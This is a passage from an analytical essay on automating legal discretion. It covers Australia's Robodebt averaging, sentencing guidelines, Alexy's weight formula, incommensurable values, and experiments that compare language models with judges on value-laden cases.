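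A woman might earn A$26,000 in a year by working 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each, then claim benefits for the other 13 and truthfully report no income for them. Her average income is A$1,000 for every fortnight of the year, including those in which she earned nothing.

Suppose, under simplified benefit rules, that she received A$600 for each fortnight without work and that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. An income of A$1,000 would reduce it by A$400. The software calculates an overpayment of A$400 for each of the 13 fortnights, and she gets a demand for A$5,200 even though she owes nothing.

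A man who earned A$1,000 every fortnight and reported none of it would have the same annual total in his tax records, but he really would owe money. The agency could not have told these two people apart from their annual figures alone. It would have needed something like payslips.

The law made the benefit depend on what she earned in each fortnight, so using an average was a decision about what counts as proof, even though dividing by 26 looks like routine data preparation. Making her disprove the result was a second legal decision, because it moved the burden of proof from the agency to her. LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, notes that officials had used averaging before Robodebt, but seldom and usually by agreement. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the public inquiry into the scheme, explained in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common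 sense* that students are especially unlikely to have steady earnings, because their academic year does not match the tax year.

That inquiry, a royal commission, reported in July 2023. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's summary, it found that the scheme was flawed from the start, did not calculate income as social security law required, and often produced wrong results. It also found that the demands had caused people and their families suffering. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted its verdict that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". InDaily's *Robodebt public servants face prosecution after royal commission report* (2023) reported that more than A$750 million had been wrongly recovered from 381,000 people.

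The algorithm was simple and its division was easy to check, but the people whose job was to check the scheme did not know enough about it. The royal commission found that the proposal to Cabinet mentioned neither the averaging nor another department's advice that it was unlawful. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, concluded that the scheme complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues in that other department while the proposal was being prepared, and that a second had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people the royal commission had referred to it.

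Robodebt fits neither claim about discretion well. The agency treated an average as proof of what somebody earned in a given fortnight. The law gave no one that power, so there was no discretion for automation to abolish or move. The officials who designed and defended the policy made the key decisions, not the programmers. Bovens and Zouridis were right to look at the people behind the software, but system designers are not always the most important of them.

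The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which concern choices of this kind. It recommended that agencies document the assumptions behind their compliance measures and consult front-line staff on new programmes. It said agencies that automate decisions should explain the process in plain language, give people a clear path to review, and open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. An expert who saw the rule "divide annual income by 26" could have spotted the problem in minutes. The commission also asked the government to consider a body with the power to audit automated decisions.

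### Codified justice, with and without AI

Automation may also change what people want from a court. In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019), Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman distinguish two ideals. Equitable justice relies on discretionary moral judgment, so a judge considers the person and the circumstances and may depart from the usual result. Codified justice favours standard procedures that give the same result on the same facts. Re and Solow-Niederman predict that AI will push courts towards codified justice, and that this change will reinforce itself. Machines offer speed and at least the appearance of impartiality, so people come to value uniformity more, which makes machines more acceptable as judges.

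The Dutch traffic fines look like an early instance of the effect Re and Solow-Niederman predicted. The legislature replaced individual assessment with a fixed tariff when the computers arrived, and a system that could not consider excuses then seemed to work properly. But the fines cover one kind of minor offence, and Re and Solow-Niederman did not measure a change in courts. Language models might even weaken the effect. The law was simplified partly because older software needed facts in a standard form, whereas a language model can work from an ordinary letter.

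American judges had already worked under codified justice without any AI. In 1984 Congress set up a commission to reduce the differences between sentences that federal judges gave for similar crimes. Its guidelines, which took effect in 1987, contain a table of 43 offence levels by six categories of criminal history. Each cell gives a range of months in prison. A judge added up points for the offence and the offender's record, found the cell and, except in limited circumstances, had to choose a sentence within the range.

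The commission faced some of the same choices as a software designer. It started from data on about 10,000 past cases, but departed from past practice where it thought judges had been wrong, as with some economic crimes that they had often punished with probation. Following a ratio in a 1986 statute, it treated one gram of crack cocaine like 100 grams of powder cocaine. Critics argued that much of the judges' discretion had gone to prosecutors, whose choice of charges could largely determine the cell in the sentencing table.

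The guidelines stopped being mandatory with *United States v. Booker* (2005). The table allowed a sentence of at most 21 years and 10 months for Freddie Booker's drug offence, based on the jury's findings. The judge then found that Booker had possessed more crack than the jury knew about and had obstructed justice, which raised the table's minimum to 30 years. The Supreme Court held that this violated the right to a jury trial, because a judge's findings had raised the maximum sentence the law allowed. The Court therefore made the guidelines advisory. Judges must still calculate and consider the range, but they may sentence outside it.

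In *Booker*, the Court objected to who had found the facts, so the case does not support the view that a table cannot weigh values. But the Court's solution let judges contest the values in the table by changing its legal effect, without changing the table itself. In *Kimbrough v. United States* (2007), the Court confirmed that a judge could give a lower sentence because he thought the crack ratio unfair.

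### The case for fixing values in advance

Individual judgment can also do harm. The Dutch officials who gave girls smaller grants did not need a published rule about sewing. To make software do the same, someone would have to write the rule down, where students could find it and newspapers could print it. Zouridis and colleagues worried about the power of designers, but they thought automation had made large agencies more equitable in many respects because the prejudices of individual officials no longer affected who got a benefit. The literature review *Digital discretion* similarly suggests that automation can strengthen ethical and democratic values while weakening professional and relational ones.

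Courts have the same problem with unequal treatment. If one judge would take €50 off the painter's bill for streaks and another would take €300, the result depends on which judge hears the case. A legislature could debate a tariff for bad paintwork in public, and voters could punish it for a foolish one. Voters have no such control over 500 judges who each apply their own unstated tariff.

This is a good argument for making values public, but automation does not do that by itself. The federal sentencing table was public, and defendants could argue about which cell they belonged in. Robodebt's averaging, however, did not appear in the proposal that Cabinet approved. Bovens and Zouridis wanted parliaments to review how agencies translate statutes into software, and agencies to publish their decision trees online. Without such measures, a value fixed in advance can be harder to find than one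 in a judge's written reasons.

Applying the same formula to everyone does not guarantee equal treatment. Australia's Robodebt scheme divided everyone's annual income by 26, which gave roughly the right answer for a clerk on a steady salary and the wrong one for a casual worker. A wrong formula also affects everyone it covers, whereas a judge with strange ideas about reasonable care affects the people who come before her, and other judges can overrule her. A single formula should at least be easier to correct, although the Australian government took about four years to correct this one.

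Bovens and Zouridis also proposed hardship clauses, under which people can point to circumstances the software does not cover. Such a clause would let the driver explain about the hospital. It would also bring back some of the old inequality, because drivers who know how to ask would get a human's attention and the rest would pay the standard fine.

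## Whether weighing values can be reduced to calculation

A sentencing table contains value judgments made before any case is heard. A more ambitious idea is to calculate how values should be weighed in each case. Constitutional law is the obvious place to try this, because courts in many countries already weigh rights by a step-by-step method called proportionality review.

Suppose a statute allows judges to order newspapers to delete the names of people with old convictions from their online archives. A judge issues an order for a man who committed fraud 20 years ago, and the newspaper complains that it violates free speech. A court reviewing the order asks whether it protects the man's privacy at all (suitability) and whether something milder, such as hiding the article from search engines, would protect his privacy just as well (necessity). A machine might help answer these questions,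 which are mostly factual. If the order passes both tests, the court still has to decide whether the gain in privacy is worth the loss of free speech. Lawyers call this last step balancing, or proportionality in the narrow sense.

### Alexy's weight formula

Balancing looks like a pure value judgment, and the philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought that it had no rational standards. The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, disagreed. He started from the principle that the more a measure harms one right, the more important it must be to satisfy the other, and he expressed this as a formula:

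*W* = (*I*₁ × *W*₁ × *R*₁) / (*I*₂ × *W*₂ × *R*₂)

*I*₁ is how intensely the order interferes with the first right, here free speech. *I*₂ is how intensely the lack of an order would interfere with the second right, privacy. Alexy grades both as light, moderate or serious, scored as 1, 2 and 4.

*W*₁ and *W*₂ are abstract weights, which measure how important each right is regardless of the circumstances. The right to life, for example, has a higher abstract weight than a general freedom to do as one likes. If the two weights are equal, they cancel out.

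*R*₁ and *R*₂ stand for the reliability of the factual assumptions on each side. Each is 1 if the assumptions are reliable, ½ if they are plausible, and ¼ if they are merely not evidently false. The first right prevails if *W* is above 1, and the second if it is below 1.

In the archive case, suppose free speech and privacy have equal abstract weight. The court considers the interference with free speech serious (4) because newspapers might stop keeping full archives, but this prediction is only plausible (½). The harm to the man's privacy is moderate (2) and certain (1), since he has shown that employers found the article and turned him down. The formula gives (4 × ½) / (2 × 1) = 1, which Alexy calls a stalemate.

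Balancing doesn't determine a result when the competing values weigh the same, so somebody has discretion. *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* explains that an interference with a right is disproportionate only if it outweighs the end the authorities are pursuing. If a newspaper challenges an order restricting it, the order therefore stands in a tie.

Suppose another judge accepts the same facts but thinks a man who did commit fraud can't complain much when employers learn of it. She grades the harm to his privacy as light, so the bottom of the fraction falls from 2 to 1, *W* rises to 2, and the newspaper wins. The arithmetic is easy in both cases. The outcome depends on whether the judge grades the harm as moderate or light, and the formula takes that grade as an input.

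Alexy accepts this. He writes that the formula's real premises are "not numbers but judgments", and he thinks its merit is to show which judgments a court has to defend. It can also reveal a judgment that the court never stated. When Germany's constitutional court upheld the ban on cannabis, it found the legislature's claims about the drug's dangers no more than plausible, so *R*₂ is ½. The danger to public health can score 4 at most, so the bottom of the fraction is at most 2. The ban was certain to restrict liberty, so *R*₁ is 1. For *W* not to exceed 1, the court must have regarded a criminal ban as at most a moderate interference with liberty. A critic who thinks the interference is serious can challenge that judgment directly.

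The strongest argument for bringing calculation into value judgments is that a program could run the same check on thousands of rulings and find courts that grade similar interferences differently.

Some writers want more than a consistency check. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) draws on Alexy's theory and suggests that AI "could learn to emulate this balancing". *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) argues that protecting fundamental rights is compatible with quantifying risks to them, which several legal scholars doubt. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and the paper interprets "combination" as a balancing exercise. As in the bail example, data can help estimate the probability, but somebody still has to grade the severity.

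### What the grades depend on

The German satirical magazine *Titanic* called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and in a later issue a "cripple". A regional court awarded him DM 12,000 in damages, and the magazine complained to the constitutional court.

According to Alexy, the constitutional court considered the award a serious interference with free speech because it might deter the magazine from publishing similar satire. It considered "born Murderer" a moderate or even light interference with the officer's rights, since the magazine had given several people joke descriptions, including the federal president, a "born Citizen". The damages for that phrase were therefore disproportionate. The court considered "cripple" a serious interference, since people currently see the word as humiliating. With serious interference on both sides, the formula gives 4/4, and the court let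 the damages for that word stand.

A program would need knowledge of how satire works and what a word meant to Germans at the time to calculate this case. Alexy similarly notes that the grades presuppose ideas about what threatens free speech and what it means to have dignity. *Robert Alexy's balancing* criticizes the method more harshly, for giving judges an "uncontrollable power" to assign weights. But Alexy can answer that judges must give reasons for their grades and that others can challenge those reasons.

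The result also depends on the numbers chosen, and in the archive case three scales give three different results. Alexy prefers 1, 2 and 4 to 1, 2 and 3 because he thinks that a right's resistance to interference grows at an increasing rate as the interference becomes more intense. He illustrates this with a finer scale of nine grades, each worth twice the one before, on which life imprisonment for dropping a cigar stub scores 256 against 1. Such growth in resistance is a good reason for the steps between grades to grow, but not for them to double.

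| Values for light, moderate and serious | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | (3 × ½) / (2 × 1) = 0.75 | Privacy prevails |
| 1, 2, 4 | (4 × ½) / (2 × 1) = 1 | Stalemate |
| 1, 3, 9 | (9 × ½) / (3 × 1) = 1.5 | Free speech prevails |

In all three rows, the judges agree that the interference with speech is serious but uncertain, and the harm to privacy moderate but certain. The legal scholar Niels Petersen raised this kind of objection. Borowski replied in *On Apples and Oranges* (2013) that a court only needs to know which side weighs more, and that Alexy uses numbers merely to illustrate the answer. The reply works for the simplest version of the formula, since "serious" outweighs "moderate" on any rising scale. It fails once the formula includes reliability, because the court then has to compare a serious but uncertain harm with a moderate but certain one, and the grades alone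 don't determine which weighs more. Riehm also criticised the scale as opaque.

A finer scale would not help much. Alexy thinks lawyers can use about nine grades at most, because people can't justify a grade they don't understand, and nobody would understand a category like "seriously slightly moderate". A program could easily grade an interference to two decimal places, but the court would then have to explain to the losing side why the grade was 2.37 rather than 2.41.

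### Whether different values fit on one scale

The formula also works only if free speech and privacy can be measured on the same scale. The American judge Antonin Scalia thought that weighing competing interests was often like asking whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy. Philosophers call this problem incommensurability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Incommensurable Values* uses the term for two options when neither is better and they are not equally good.

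That may sound impossible, but there is an argument for it. Joseph Raz imagined a person choosing between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. With a pay rise added, the argument runs as follows:

1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. The legal career with slightly higher pay is better than the original legal career.
3. The better-paid legal career is still not better than the musical one.
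4. Therefore the two original careers were not equally good. If they had been, any improvement to one would have made it better than the other.

The same thing can happen in court. Suppose the judge in the archive case is torn between making the order and refusing it. The man then agrees that a public library may keep one complete copy of the newspaper, which makes the order slightly less harmful to free speech. This concession would settle the case if the two options had been exactly equal, but more likely the judge is as torn as before.

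Critics doubt that anyone can know the premises are true. One career may be better, but the person may lack the information to see it, in which case a machine with more information might judge better than she can. Or "better" may be vague like "bald", as the philosopher John Broome argues, so that in borderline cases it is neither true nor false that one option is better. More information would not help then, just as counting a man's hairs would not settle whether he is bald. Someone would have to draw a line, as judges do with other vague terms.

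Alexy's formula handles the library copy better than one might expect. One copy in a library would hardly turn a serious interference into a moderate one, so the result would still be 1, a stalemate. Two sides can reach a stalemate without having exactly the same value, because they need only get the same score on a crude scale. But a program that calculated intensities to several decimal places would treat the library copy as decisive.

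Ruth Chang, a philosopher of law at Oxford, accepts that neither of the two careers is better and that they aren't equal, but thinks people can still compare them. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to somebody hopeless. Mozart is comparable with the hopeless sculptor because he is clearly more creative. If one small step can't make a comparison impossible, Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. Since neither is more creative and they aren't equal, Chang concludes that there is a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par".

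The argument depends heavily on that small step, and similar reasoning would lead to the false conclusion that a man who loses one hair at a time never goes bald. But parity describes hard cases well, because a judge who is torn over the archive can still say a great deal about how the two sides compare.

Parity would also complicate automation. According to Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, if a machine is merely uncertain which option is better, nothing about the options themselves forbids it to pick one at random, but when options are on a par, a coin toss is never justified that way. She argues that current designs don't allow for choices between options on a par. In an interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), she calls forcing a ranking on them "a kind of value distortion" and says machines should learn to recognise hard choices and present them to people. She now leads a research project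 on designing such systems, according to Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*.

Others are less hopeful. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, treats parity as a limit on what AI can and should decide. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that agents built to optimise several objectives at once are structurally unable to identify incommensurable options. If that is right, such a system could not detect when a case should go to a judge.

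However, parity is a problem for judges too. If making the order and refusing it are on a par, there is no better option for a judge to find. Chang argues that a person in this position can commit herself to one option and thereby create a reason to stick with it. This makes sense for a career, where the person who commits herself also lives with the result. It is much less attractive in court, where the judge makes the commitment but the newspaper or the man has to live with the result, and another judge could commit herself the other way the next day. Parity would explain why somebody needs the authority to choose, which is close to Hart's view of unsettled law, but it doesn't show that a judge must have that authority.

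Alexy answers the incommensurability objection by arguing that a court compares how much DM 12,000 and an insult each matter under the constitution, never the two directly. A common point of view and a scale, even a crude one, are enough to make the two sides commensurable. Judges already grade importance in this way and defend their grades in public, and Alexy thinks that anyone who calls this impossible must also claim that lawyers can't argue rationally about what the constitution requires. Borowski adds that even apples and oranges can be compared by price per pound. Borowski defends a moderate position, on which balancing gives one rational answer in some cases but not in all.

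That seems right for plain cases. The German court called it "obvious" that tobacco companies could be made to print health warnings, because the burden on them was light and the health risk was serious. But lawyers who share a constitution and argue perfectly rationally can still disagree about whether the harm to the man in the archive is light or moderate. Unlike the price of apples, which a market sets, the weight of his privacy is itself in dispute.

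### Learning the weights from past judgments

Developers might avoid arguing over how much weight each value deserves by having a program learn the weights from thousands of past judgments. No one would have to decide how much weight to give privacy, because judges have already decided it many times.

Courts sometimes put a monetary value on a violated right. The European Court of Human Rights awards money for harm that has no market price, such as distress. *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (2026) presents a benchmark for testing programs that predict those awards.

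The results of prediction research are less impressive than they once looked. *The Judge Variable* (2025) recounts the history of this research at the same court. In 2016 researchers reported 79% accuracy on 584 cases split evenly between the two outcomes. Critics objected to the small sample and got lower accuracy when they used similar methods on more cases. A later study reached 82% with 11,000 cases, but more recent work with 20,000 cases and newer models had more modest results.

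Only 12 of 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions actually did so, according to a review cited in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024). Many of the others gave the program the text of the judgment, which includes the verdict.

*Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) avoided this mistake by using only documents filed before the outcome, and it tested its models on later cases than the ones they were trained on. The forecasts were right for about 60% of documents, compared with 45% for always guessing the most common outcome. The most confident forecasts of a win or a loss were right for 95 to 97% of documents, but only about 5% of documents got one. So a program may be very good at spotting cases whose outcome is already nearly certain, which are also the cases where a judge's discretion matters least.

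Even perfect accuracy would leave three difficulties, the most obvious being a change in social values. Suppose developers have 1,000 judgments about insults to disabled people. Judges graded the insult as light (1) in the 900 older cases and as serious (4) in the 100 newest, so the average grade is 1.3. Against a serious interference with free speech, the formula gives 4/1.3, or about 3, and a magazine like *Titanic* wins easily. A court that used only the new grade would get 4/4, or 1, and let the damages stand.

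The developers could give recent cases more weight, but how much more depends on whether they think the new attitude is an improvement or a passing fashion. *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) tested models on three periods of Ukrainian court decisions, divided at the start of 2014 and the start of 2022, and acknowledges that these dates are somewhat arbitrary. Retraining can update a model after judges change their minds, but if the program decides all the cases, the only new training data would be its own decisions.

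A case without precedent is also difficult because the records don't show which resemblance to earlier cases matters. If a painter's spraying robot ruins a hallway, a program can compare him with painters who use brushes or with people who operate dangerous machines, and the two comparisons may lead to different standards of care. Judges also decide new cases by analogy, and *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* describes its most useful signal, the outcome of comparable earlier cases, as "a statistical counterpart of reasoning by analogy". But a judge has to explain why she compares the robot to a brush, and an appeal court can reject her explanation. A well-designed program might instead report low confidence and pass the case to her.

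Unjust precedent is the worst of the three because the program can fail without any sign of error. American courts upheld racially segregated schools for decades before the Supreme Court ruled such segregation unconstitutional in *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954. A program trained on those earlier judgments would have learned that segregation was lawful, and it would have looked more accurate the better it learned this. Its developers could remove the unjust judgments from the data, but they would need a moral standard from outside the data to identify them.

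### Predicting a judgment and justifying one

These difficulties all arise because the program predicts what the court will do, whereas a judge has to work out what it should do. The judge is like Hart's player, who applies the scoring rule instead of guessing the scorer's next call.

*Legal Judgment Prediction (LJP) Amid the Advent of Autonomous AI Legal Reasoning* (2020) discusses the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who described law in terms of what courts will do, and quotes a later scholar, D'Amato, who suggested that people could "treat the prediction as the law". This is sensible advice for the newspaper's lawyer, who wants to know whether publishing will be expensive, but it is useless to the judge, because she would have to predict her own decision to find out what to decide.

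A fact can also help predict a ruling without being a good reason for it. Suppose one judge sides with newspapers far more often than her colleagues do. A program will predict rulings better if its data include which judge has the case, but no judge could write in her judgment that the newspaper wins because she is the one hearing the case.

*Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models* (2024) provides some evidence that models can predict outcomes well without following a judge's legal reasoning. The researchers trained several models to predict from the facts of a case whether somebody had broken a particular law, then compared the precedents the models relied on with those the judge had used. How well a model predicted outcomes was a poor guide to how closely its use of precedent matched the judge's. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*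 concludes that prediction systems should not make decisions or final recommendations, although a well-tested one could help lawyers see which features of a brief are associated with losing.

A serious reply in defense of the learned weights is that human judges also reason from precedent, and many have upheld unjust rules. Following earlier cases treats people equally and lets them plan, so an earlier decision gives a judge a reason to decide the same way, as well as evidence of what her colleagues will do.

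But a judge can also ask whether the earlier decision was right. Alexy uses this point to answer Habermas, who thought that weighing values was either arbitrary or merely followed custom. Alexy says this would be true only if the existence of precedents mattered and their correctness did not. A program that learns only to match past outcomes fits Habermas's description, because it is trained to treat every departure from a past judgment as an error. Language models are harder to classify, since they can argue against a precedent as readily as for it.

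How much this matters depends on the court. A trial judge may have to follow a higher court's ruling even if she thinks it unjust, so a good prediction of what that court would do comes close to a statement of her duty. A supreme court that can overrule its own decisions has no higher court whose rulings it could predict.

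## How language models and judges decide value-laden cases in experiments

Published judgments are a poor guide to how much a judge's feelings about the parties affected the result, because real cases differ in too many ways at once. Experiments avoid this problem by giving different judges the same file with one or two details changed. Since 2025, researchers have also given such files to language models, so they can compare how judges and models decide the same case.

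### A war crimes appeal with two defendants

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal in a war crimes case. The researchers made small changes to a real case from an international tribunal and wrote briefs that focused on one easy issue of law. They varied whether the lower court's decision agreed or conflicted with an earlier precedent, and whether the defendant was sympathetic or unsympathetic. Each judge saw only one of the four versions.

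In a survey, law professors expected that the precedent would affect the judges' decisions more than the defendant's personal characteristics would. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which the judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, but did not mention the defendant's personal characteristics.

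Only 31 judges took part, according to later papers, so each version had about eight. If the 45 percent means percentage points, as it probably does, the gap is about seven judges in a group of 15 or 16. Even so, in the working-paper version Spamann and Klöhn calculated that chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The lack of an observed effect of precedent is weaker evidence, because a modest effect could easily go undetected in such a small study and the precedent was itself weak.

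A larger experiment, *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann et al., 2021), addresses part of this worry. In it, 299 judges from seven countries, including China, France and the United States, decided an international criminal appeal and set a sentence. This time some judges received a precedent that strongly favoured the defendant. The files also contained a short, medium or long prison sentence as an anchor, a number that may pull the judge's own number towards it. The precedent's effect was barely detectable. It was estimated to be smaller than the effects of the defendant's character and the anchor, and the data ruled out its being much larger than either.

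### The same cases with a language model

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated the 2016 experiment with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Changing the precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and changing the defendant did not, which was the reverse of the judges' results. Posner and Saran call this formalism, meaning that the decision follows the legal materials and ignores everything else. They rewrote the instructions to try to make the model decide more like a human judge, but this did not work.

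GPT-4o did resemble the law students in an earlier experiment. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) gave the same case to 91 students at elite American law schools, who also followed the precedent and ignored the defendant.

Posner suggested a reason in an April 2026 lecture, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. Models learn from the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in published opinions, and have no access to what moved the judges. The 2016 experiment fits this explanation well. If judges' written reasons leave out the defendant's character even when it affects the result, a model trained on them will learn to leave it out too. Law students also learn mostly from published opinions, which might explain why they resemble the models, although none of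 these experiments tested the idea.

In their second paper, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran replaced GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5, released in August 2025, and again copied an experiment on real judges. In the original experiment, reported in *Law Matters*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, a passenger is hurt while a friend is giving him a lift, and the versions of the case differ in where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties are, and whether the law is a rule or a standard.

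The legal question was which state's law applied, and the answer could limit the passenger's damages. A rule might require the court to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. A standard might instead require the law of the state with the closest connection to the dispute, leaving the judge to decide what makes a connection close.

Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges or that rules constrained them more than standards did, and no sign that sympathy influenced them. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that many judges had awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap. GPT-5, by contrast, always reached the result that the law appeared to require, under both the rule and the standard.

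In the war crimes appeal, the judges responded to a person and the model did not. In the accident case, neither detectably did, but the judges still departed from the law. It therefore oversimplifies both results to say that models follow the law and judges follow their feelings.

In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) tested the conflict between law and fairness more directly. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with short written cases and about 50,000 decisions in all. The humans balanced the two considerations, but the models largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasons when told to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide justly.

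If the models treated the painter's late claim this way, a model told to apply the law would reject it even though he was in hospital on the last day for filing, while the same model told to be fair would allow it and give the deadline no weight. A judge would probably think that deadlines matter but that being in hospital may outweigh this one. The person who writes the model's instruction would therefore decide the outcome before the model reads the file.

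Katz and Zamir made the models somewhat less formalistic by asking them to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict a judge's decision instead of making their own, but the models remained far more rigid than people. Adding precedents made little difference, even though precedent strongly affected GPT-4o in the war crimes appeal. Perhaps the precedent in that appeal helped establish what the law was, whereas a model that already has a clear rule may gain nothing from seeing another court apply it.

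How formalist a model is also seems to depend on the role researchers give it. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (September 2026) had models play jurors with varied backgrounds in controversial criminal cases. The simulated jurors held on to early impressions, and their ideology or affinity with the defendant influenced their decisions. An emotional statement from the defendant could help or hurt him. Some of this must come from the assigned backgrounds, since a model told to play someone with strong political opinions will tend to express them. Still, the results suggest that language models can respond to a defendant as a person.

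### Whether a model gives the same answer twice

Models do better than people on the easiest test of stability, which is to ask the same question again. Katz and Zamir found far less variation among the models' decisions than among the humans'. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two invented cases, one of rape and one of violence, and the models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges'.

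Rewording the question is a harder test. A federal appeals judge once asked a language model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He could have asked for a yes or no, a rating from one to ten, or a choice between two descriptions of the work. The answer should stay the same, because the wording of the question does not change what the policy covers.

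*Not ready for the bench* (October 2025) found that changing the format of a question about the ordinary meaning of a legal text could lead a model to a very different conclusion, and that the models' answers correlated only weakly to moderately with people's. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) similarly calls the published results in favour of interpreting law with models "brittle and frequently arbitrary". It also questions whether these methods measure what they are supposed to. A model might give the same answer to every version of the trampoline question and still be wrong about how people use the word.

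The choice of model can matter too. Rizner, a product manager at the legal software company Filevine, argues that a firm or court buying an AI legal tool is in effect making "a choice among competing philosophies of contract". Lawyers have long disagreed about whether a contract is a promise that people ought to keep or an option to perform or pay damages. If he is right, two models could each be consistent and still give opposite advice. He recommends checking high-stakes advice against several systems, and suggests that parties who expect AI to help settle their disputes consider naming a "model of record" in advance.

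GPT-5's perfect record in the accident case suggests that at least one newer model reliably gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. It does not show that the answer would stay the same if the question were reworded.

### How far judges already follow simple rules

The rigidity of models would matter less if judges were just as rigid in practice. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 22,361 real bail decisions made by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, between 2020 and 2025. The decisions came from criminal cases, mostly the more serious misdemeanours, in which the magistrate hears both sides. The magistrate can release the defendant on a personal bond, a promise to return to court, or require a secured bond, which must be paid first. A secured bond in a misdemeanour case requires "clear and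 convincing evidence" that the defendant might flee or endanger the public, a standard that gives magistrates real discretion.

The researchers tried to reproduce each magistrate's decisions with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about matters such as the defendant's age and earlier warrants. Many different trees can fit the same decisions about equally well, so they first collected all the good ones for each magistrate. They then looked for decisions that all of these trees got wrong, which made up about 18% of cases, ranging from 2% for one magistrate to 33% for another. They removed these cases and fitted new trees, at most five questions deep, to the rest. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the new tree matched at least 85% of decisions.

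Removing the cases that no good tree could predict is bound to make the rest more predictable, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. For the magistrate the study calls Judge 4, the best tree matched 66% of decisions before the removal, and a new tree matched 92% of the remaining ones. If a magistrate had 18% of cases removed, which is the average, matching 85% of the rest means matching only about 70% of all decisions (0.85 × 0.82).

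Magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of cases, so a program that always answered "refuse" would be right that often. Manchanda and colleagues therefore also use a measure that gives equal weight to refusals and grants, on which such a program would score 50%. Judge 4's tree scored 93% on this measure, so it reflected a real pattern. Judge 2's scored only 75%, even though the researchers had let it fit the data too closely.

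The researchers read the paperwork in 100 of the unexplainable cases they had removed. They attributed all of them to form errors, missing information about events in other counties, or details of the case that the database did not record. In one pair of cases, both men were charged with family assault. One had threatened a woman and slammed a car door on her ankle. The other had punched his wife repeatedly and hit their three-month-old child. The first man got a personal bond, and the second didn't because his assaults were more violent.

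The study treats such cases as noise, which makes sense when fitting a tree to data that contain only the charge. But the magistrate based her decision on the difference between the two assaults, which is the kind of detail a standard leaves her free to consider. The study therefore supports a narrower claim than its title suggests, namely that simple rules describe many bail decisions well once the cases that depended on something unrecorded are excluded.

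Its findings on consistency are more troubling for judges. In cases with similar recorded features, the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, but two different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time. If every magistrate refused a personal bond at random in 82.5% of cases, two of them would agree about 71% of the time, so the lower figure suggests that some are much stricter than others. The trees for Judges 4 and 9 gave opposite results for 94% of defendants aged 24 or under.

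Age was an important predictor for all 21 magistrates. Whether the defendant was African American was among the 15 most important predictors for 12 of them. This is a good reason to investigate whether those 12 discriminated, but it does not prove that they did, since race may be correlated with something missing from the records.

Each magistrate seems to follow a fairly steady policy, and these policies conflict, as Rizner thinks the philosophies of different models do. A court that used one model for everybody would remove the disagreement by imposing a single policy, which might be Judge 4's or Judge 9's.

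### What counted as the right answer

Researchers can test a bail prediction by checking whether the defendant returned to court, but they have no such test for whether he deserved the benefit of the doubt. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the risk scores that some judges use and similarly note that the legal correctness of an opinion is intrinsically difficult to measure. The experiments deal with this difficulty in very different ways.

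*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (November 2025) tested language models on the qualifying exam for the Polish chamber that hears appeals over public contracts. Their factual correctness averaged 72%, but human judges acting as examiners scored their legal reasoning below 40%. One examiner said that a draft judgment "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". When another language model graded the answers, its grades differed substantially from the examiners', so language models may be unreliable for evaluating machine judges.

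| Experiment | Who or what decided | What counted as right |
|---|---|---|
| War crimes appeal | 31 US judges, 91 students, GPT-4o | No fixed answer; researchers measured what changed the result |
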